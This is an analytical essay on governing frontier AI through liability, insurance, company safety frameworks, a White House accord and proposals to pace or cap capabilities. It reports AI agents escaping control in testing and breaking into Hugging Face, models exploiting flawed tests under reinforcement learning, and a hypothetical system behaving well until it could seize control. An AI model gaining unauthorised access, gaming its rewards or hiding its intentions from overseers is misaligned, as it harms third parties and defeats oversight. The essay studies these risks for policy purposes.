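Liability works best when one company's system harms one identifiable victim by a measurable amount. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* recounts how a court made Air Canada honour a discount its chatbot had invented. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over an AI-written search summary. According to *The coverage gap*, Wolf River alleges that the summary falsely reported a state lawsuit against it and cost it $25 million in sales in 2024.

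Other victims would struggle to prove what caused their loss. Suppose criminals start using a model to write fraudulent emails, and the number of people defrauded in a city rises from 100 to 150 a year. The model accounts for 50 of the 150 cases, but nobody can tell which 50. A civil claimant usually has to show that the alleged cause more likely than not led to the loss. Each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that the model did, so all 150 could lose. Trout expects similar trouble when many AI agents from different companies interact and cause harm together.

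Small losses spread over many people are also hard to recover. If a faulty model costs 10 million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. Lawyers can combine such claims in a class action, though only if somebody notices the pattern.

Victims may also go unpaid because the company is *judgment-proof*, economists' term for a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental damage. He tests whether frontier developers have the same problem by imagining that each suddenly owes $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he considers it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay. He thinks several start-ups plausibly could not pay, and is unsure about OpenAI.

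Some of those figures are out of date. Anthropic, which Trout classed as a start-up, had $131 billion in hand when it filed to go public. The largest developers therefore seem able to pay for ordinary harms, and even for a $20 billion disaster.

Trout had previously treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that it was not. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share, the ease with which rivals can copy safety research, and founders' overconfidence. If he is right, making developers richer or requiring them to hold reserves would do little to improve safety.

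But no company could pay for the damage in the worst cases, and after an extreme catastrophe there might be no court to order payment or claimant to receive it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. Ordinary damages therefore give developers less incentive to prevent these catastrophes than to prevent smaller harms.

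### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for those catastrophes in advance. If an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have been far worse, its developer would pay compensation plus *punitive damages*, an extra sum that reflects the catastrophe it risked.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage, but one such escape in 10,000 would instead cause a catastrophe, with $10 trillion of harm beyond what the company could pay. Each escape then carries an expected $1 billion of harm for which nobody could collect damages. Under ordinary damages, a safeguard that prevents one escape saves the developer $10 million, so the developer would not spend $200 million on it. If the court added $1 billion in punitive damages, the same safeguard would save the developer $1.01 billion, far more than it costs.

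US law would have to change first because it greatly limits punitive damages, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance in the example were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the right award would be $10 million, not $1 billion. Expert witnesses could disagree by that much, and courts would have no record of past catastrophes to check their estimates against.

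The proposal also depends on near misses happening and becoming known. Weil concedes that it can deter large disasters only if smaller, likelier incidents come first. If a system behaved well until it could seize control irreversibly, courts would have no earlier incident to punish. Heavy damages would give developers a reason to hide near misses, or to prevent the visible incidents without reducing the underlying danger. California's reporting law would not always expose near misses, because it excludes most losses of control that injure nobody.

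Liability also can't easily cover harm caused by the race between AI developers. One company's progress may push the leading developers to move faster and take less care. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil writes that making that company pay for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

Scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability given these gaps. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that it should mostly serve as a stopgap until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem of frontier AI. His case is strongest for dangers that cause many small accidents before a large one. For a danger that might give no warning, a rule that applies before the harm seems safer.

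### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance could turn the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly expense. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing $2 billion of damage might ignore the risk for decades, but an insurer covering it would charge at least $20 million every year. If the insurer charged safer developers less, developers would have a reason to take care before anything went wrong.

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for the accident. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices improve safety more than moral hazard reduces it. Trout sets out when that is likely. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although he says the company did not fund the research.

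Trout sees the most potential in catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, since customers already push developers to prevent common faults in their products. He recommends that governments require the few leading developers to buy insurance against such catastrophes, on these conditions:

- Each policy covers at least about $2 billion and cannot exclude the disasters that insurers normally leave out, such as failures of critical infrastructure.
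- Developers cannot use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would have little independence.
- One specialised insurer covers all the leading developers. If several competed, each could undercut the others on price and copy their safety research without paying for it.
- The developers ideally own the insurer together, as a *mutual*. They would then share the savings from every accident they prevented and have a reason to watch each other.
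- The law assigns liability clearly and preferably without requiring fault. Under negligence, a single insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low.

Nuclear power provides a partial model. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on the findings. It was already insuring operators when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, so inspection by an insurer did not prevent the accident. Afterwards, operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. Trout credits this arrangement with substantially raising safety standards, but it is backed by a government regulator that can revoke licences.

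A premium alone would probably not change the largest developers' behavior much. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10% of the maximum payout. At that price, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, at most about four hours of Anthropic's revenue. Insurers would have a stronger effect if they could refuse cover and developers could not legally operate without it.

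Critics doubt that insurers could judge which developers are safe. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point to insurers' difficulties with cyberattacks, where companies' defences and attackers' methods keep changing. Trout answers that an insurer can demand precautions without pricing the risk exactly, much as cyber insurers require customers to use two-step login. The insurer could also charge more when a model is used more widely, which would discourage reckless expansion even if it did not reward careful design. But his review of past disasters partly supports the critics. Insurers coped fairly well with risks they had recognised but could not measure precisely, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Covid lockdowns caught them unprepared.

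### What insurers will cover

Insurers do not yet offer cover on the scale that Trout recommends. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re sells a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from AI models' errors. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

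AI companies have ordinary business insurance, and in 2025 brokers generally expected it to cover common AI accidents such as false statements and copyright violations. But Trout writes that these policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the worst things an AI system might cause.

Insurers are also removing more ordinary AI risks from general business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses for this purpose. One excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower one excludes defamation and similar claims but leaves physical harm covered, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according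 to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers do not necessarily use the exclusions they file, and AIG said when it filed that it had no immediate plans to.

The specialist policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. Read strictly, that exclusion could leave most frontier models uncovered.

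Insurers are particularly worried about one fault causing thousands of claims at once. An insurer can usually pay for a house fire because its other customers' houses do not burn down on the same day. But thousands of businesses may depend on the same AI model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims.

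The lack of cover does not necessarily weaken developers' incentives. A rich developer without insurance pays for its own accidents, so it still has a reason to prevent them. Exclusions can also strengthen the market pressure Tsoy described, because a travel agency whose policy no longer covers its chatbot has more reason to pay for a reliable one. But a developer without an insurer has no outside inspector with money at stake. Some industry officials want the US government to cover the largest losses. That would make developers less careful by moving those losses to taxpayers, unless developers paid for the protection according to their risk.

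### Who answers for an agent's acts

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore cannot argue that it should not have to pay because nobody told its AI agent to do what it did.

A case against OpenAI will test how much that rule achieves. On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and a law firm sued the company because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on a state hacking law that covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission, or causes such access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

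The rule against blaming the AI removes one defence, but it may not be enough to win the case. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the company has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. LASST argues that OpenAI already knew its agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Section 1714.46 also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

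### California against OpenAI

California's own suit avoids some of these difficulties because the state can seek penalties and court orders without showing how much money any particular victim lost. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on behalf of the people of California on 16 November 2026.

The suit makes two legal claims, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out:

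- *Unfair competition.* California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- *Public nuisance.* This is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, a comparison much like Hand's test for negligence.

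Bonta has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew could carry out cyberattacks. The office also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

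The office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). But 80 failures would make it harder to call the break-in unforeseeable, especially if many came before it.

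Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation, since a million violations would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but profits from an internal test may be hard to identify.

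A court order could matter more than these penalties. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI develop and test its models safely, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. If that delayed a model by a month, as in the earlier example, the $200 million cost of the delay alone would be 500 times a $400,000 penalty. OpenAI would also have to change how it worked before another accident happened, and could not simply pay the penalty and carry on as before. The order could also cover internal testing, where Europe's rules are weak and California's mostly require disclosure.

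OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to "single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes him as saying OpenAI has worked extensively since the break-in to understand and address the problem.

That reply has limits as a legal defence, because a practice can be careless even if everyone follows it. Hand ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners were at fault for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry did without them. The reply is stronger as a policy argument, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals, and in Gan's model one careful company alone does not reduce the risk much.

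Several nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division together, asking a court to stop them from developing more advanced models (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation, though Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

No court has yet ruled on California's claim that OpenAI broke the law. Even before a ruling, the case could force the company to hand over internal documents, and the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several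 times. If the two sides settle before trial, much of the evidence may never become public.

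## Companies' promises and proposals for common limits

Courts usually act after an accident, but a developer's own rules can stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that break their own rules. How much the rules strengthen a developer's incentive to be careful depends on what the developer promises and who can waive the promise.

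### How a safety framework works

A developer writing a safety framework first identifies a dangerous ability a model might have, such as seriously helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It sets a *capability threshold*, the point at which that ability calls for extra protection, and chooses a test of whether a model has reached it. It then names the safeguard it will add and the people who will decide whether that safeguard is good enough.

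Suppose forty volunteers without laboratory experience plan a dangerous experiment, half using the model and half using only a search engine. If the volunteers with the model produce far better plans, the model has crossed the threshold. Before releasing it, the developer has to protect the model's weights against theft and add filters that block dangerous answers.

Real results are often less clear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. A company in more of a hurry could have used the same results to justify releasing the model without those protections.

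Each company makes the decision internally. At OpenAI, a group of employees recommends safeguards, but executives can reject the advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, and at Google DeepMind, internal review bodies do. These people often have to decide when a delay would be most expensive. A press profile reposted on Readwise describes Anthropic days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, when competitors were rushing out their own models and Dario Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

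### If a rival goes ahead without the safeguard

The leading developers all make some of their promises depend on what other companies do.

| Framework | If a rival goes ahead without the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Anthropic does not promise to stop alone. It promises a delay only if it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. |
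| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Google DeepMind treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and may not adopt them if others don't. |

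Anthropic weakened its promise in stages. In 2023 it promised to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024 it widened the exception to include cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone.

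Whether that argument works depends on the danger. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make weapons, withholding an equally helpful model prevents little, because the same people can use the rival's. But an AI system can escape control regardless of what other companies have released. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%, and withholding one lowers it to 5%.

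One company's use of its exception can also trigger another's. If a careless company releases an unprotected model, OpenAI may lower its requirements, and Google DeepMind can then point to two rivals without the safeguard. Such exceptions limit how much a company can lose by being cautious, but they also let it abandon its promise under the competitive pressure that the race models describe.

One side effect of making promises legally binding is that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He takes this as a sign that a company may submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

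Developers slowed down in 2026 even as their written promises to do so weakened. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready in January. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments and says no incident prompted the delay. Both pauses are evidence against the strong claim that incentives keep developers from slowing down. But rivals cannot rely on these pauses, because each company can end its own whenever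 it likes.

### What developers spend on safety

Frontier developers do not publish audited figures for safety spending. Since much alignment work is also product work, a company could count the same salaries as either safety or product spending.

An OpenAI pledge shows how hard it is to hold a company to a promised share of computing power. In July 2023 the company pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. The 5% share in Gan's model is assumed rather than measured.

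More is known about staff. In late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Diario TI reports that these include leaders of capability research, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Researchers who move stop making models more capable, so Anthropic gives up their capability work in addition to paying their salaries. But the company has not said what fraction of its technical staff is moving.

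Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against unsafe AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade the companies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek each received a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep much more capable systems under control. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company may be safer than its grade suggests. They also predate the incidents and staff transfers of 2026.

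### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page accord, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises, asks each company to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They also have to keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
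- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The outside auditor and the board committee could matter most, because they let bad news bypass the managers responsible for a launch. But the accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text quoted by IANS leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

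A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment if anyone found out. It might also be sued for misleading the public, as California alleges OpenAI did about its testing. The accord therefore gives companies some incentive to be careful, though a much weaker one than the threat of a regulator's fine.

The accord does not slow the race in Gan's model, because each company still gains as much by moving faster. If audits led all the companies to raise safety research from 5% to 10% of their computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 59%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. If safety research rose to 25%, the companies would use all their remaining computing power for capability research, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limited their speed.

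Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If researchers learned 25% more from each month of safety research and companies kept developing AI at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the companies would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66%. Turning the accord's four layers into law would not change that response, because each company would still choose its own speed.

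Still, a fall from 75% to 53.6% is a large benefit for a measure that does not change the race. Gan does not model how well auditors perform, and some recent failures look like ones that an auditor could catch. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes a case in which Anthropic told its models that they were working in a simulation, but an outside contractor had left them connected to the internet. An auditor could check for such a connection without any breakthrough in alignment.

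History gives some support to both views. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering, with Boeing's 737 Max. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result. AI developers are much more like Boeing than the Asilomar scientists because they compete for customers and investors.

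### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His two main reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warns that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

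His plan begins with *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support, but this did not commit them to the whole plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Sam Altman endorsed pacing and promised to admit evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right."

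Evaluators change incentives by making broken promises easier to detect. A company that skips a test is more likely to be exposed, and a company willing to slow down if its rivals do can check whether they have. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can collapse when rivals take too long to discover a secret advance. An evaluator who sees training runs as they happen would shorten that delay, if rivals learn what the evaluator finds.

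An early trial shows how hard that last step is. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, which appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, describes unprecedented access to internal data and staff. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

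Mowshowitz thinks companies are not delivering the full employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, another evaluator, is so far a pilot "towards embedded evaluations". Evaluators also need to be independent. The American Conservative says that Anthropic pays Accenture, and that METR gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A regulator that assigned evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers would remove most of this problem.

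In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which appeared in November, he proposed laws that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI lists five main elements:

- Companies would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
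- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, under a system similar to bank supervision.
- A much more capable model could not help to develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- An expert agency could block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is aimed at *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then does the same, without human involvement. If a new model makes researchers twice as productive, the company that finishes it first can use it to extend its lead. A waiting period delays that advantage and gives people time to study the model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, about a sixth to a quarter of the length that Amodei wants the law to require.

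Someone inside the company could check compliance with a waiting period by looking at which model wrote the code for the next one. Checking from outside would be almost impossible. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, notes that a data centre training a model's successor looks like one answering questions about recipes. The article compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them. A waiting period would therefore be effective only if evaluators were inside every company it covers.

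Amodei also wants existing liability to remain, so a company that obeyed the new rules could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. He opposes a federal law that would prevent states from going further. These conditions make the plan harder to dismiss as a bid for legal protection, because it would add to Anthropic's duties without reducing its liability.

### A ceiling on capability

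OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable models become, rather than how quickly they improve. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until people can better understand and monitor AI. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the wider case in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They concede that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

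They want to base the limits mainly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next. Its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*

and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its loss falls to 0.69 and its perplexity to 2. A ceiling on capability is therefore a floor under perplexity.

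Under such a ceiling, companies would compete as before until they reached the limit. A company at the limit would gain no advantage from making its model more capable until it could show that its safeguards were good enough, so it would get ahead by spending money on safety. For the first limit, Altman and Brockman want the test to measure how well people can monitor a model. Companies would still compete to pass that test first, which would give them a reason to look for the cheapest way to pass it.

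Pachocki's proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published perplexity figures because the company calculated them with its own internal code. Embedded evaluators could improve on that by running the same private text through every company's models, adjusting for differences in how the models divide text into tokens.

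In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. But he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit because it measures only pretraining. It leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for good results.

The omission is large. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures that Kaplan compared, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

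| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's figures differ little between the pretraining of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed the nearly three years of progress between the two models.

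Kaplan also warns that developers could cheat. A company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training in ways that worsen the loss figure without making the model any weaker. Even honest companies would have a reason to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. For example, a model rewarded for passing a flawed test may learn to exploit the flaw. Anthropic has thousands of these training exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

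OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity alongside other tests is a partial answer. Pachocki accepts that the measure misses some improvements and is hard to compare between companies. It may still be better than counting computing power, as California and the EU do. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If his count includes everything California's SB 53 counts, those models fall below the law's threshold, though they are among the most capable in the world.

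Kaplan would combine loss with tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would add embedded auditors and a waiting period before new models help to build their successors. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these than one number. But if a rule uses several measures, somebody has to decide what happens when they conflict, and a company that wants to continue will favour the measure that allows it to.

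### When slowing down together may be illegal

US competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. An agreement to delay new models could be seen as one of these, whatever its purpose. Amodei has therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

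On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to act together, because executives can reach the same opinion and state it publicly without making an agreement.

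The White House accord, which the companies signed eleven days later, raises a milder version of the problem because it commits them to regular meetings on safety standards. Gan notes that under a US law on joint research and standards, courts judge qualifying projects by the *rule of reason*, which means they weigh the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition instead of treating the cooperation as illegal from the start. He thinks his results support treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, though they do not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

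A waiver would remove a legal risk of cooperating, but it would not make companies cooperate. In Gan's model, every company would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement to keep to the common pace. A law that binds all frontier companies would solve both problems, because a company that obeys a government's speed limit is not conspiring with its rivals. Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development.

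### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

The economist George Stigler's theory of regulation gives a reason for suspicion when an industry's leaders ask for rules. Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually secures its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Established companies lobby hard for rules that keep out competitors because each company gains a lot from them, while customers each lose a little from higher prices and few of them notice.

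A rule can put smaller competitors at a disadvantage without mentioning them. If licences, audits and evaluators cost every developer $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that sells $200 million of services a year. The American Conservative predicts that burdens of this kind would create an AI cartel by preventing new companies from getting established. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller developer Cohere, asks why a handful of dominant companies from Silicon Valley should define safety standards for the entire world.

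The timing of Amodei's first essay adds to the suspicion, because he published it as Anthropic prepared to sell shares and as cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were catching up. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were a little over four months behind the leading American models. A slowdown that preserved every company's position would protect the leaders' sales for longer. In the same article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel", though he believes that many of the people who express fears about AI are sincere.

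David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has a simpler objection. Companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's permission, he argues, so a request for government help must be a request for protection from competitors. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies can slow down on their own, but it doesn't follow that those asking for government help want protection. A company that slows down alone bears the whole commercial cost, while much of the danger from its rivals remains. In Gan's calculations, if one of the three companies cuts capability research to 5% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. If all three do so, it falls to 40%. A company that cared about both profit and safety could therefore refuse to act alone and still sincerely want a rule for everyone.

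The objection about China is harder to answer. Trump said that only China would gain from a slowdown, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If the estimate of a four-month American lead over open-weight rivals is right, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three-quarters of that lead, and a second could use up the rest, unless the rivals slowed down too.

Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can protect that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. If the leading company slows down, its followers may slow down too. Anthropic accuses some Chinese companies of copying its models' answers to train their own, and a company that learns partly by copying has less to learn from when the leader slows down. The size of this effect depends on how much of their progress comes from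 copying, which nobody outside those companies knows.

Two goals of his plan also conflict. Besides slowing American developers, he wants to hold back Chinese ones and persuade China to cooperate. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". The New Indian Express argues that greater fear of a catastrophe, not fewer chips, will make a Chinese developer that is behind stop racing. On that view, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing would do more to bring about an agreement than export controls would, but it would not preserve the American lead in the meantime.

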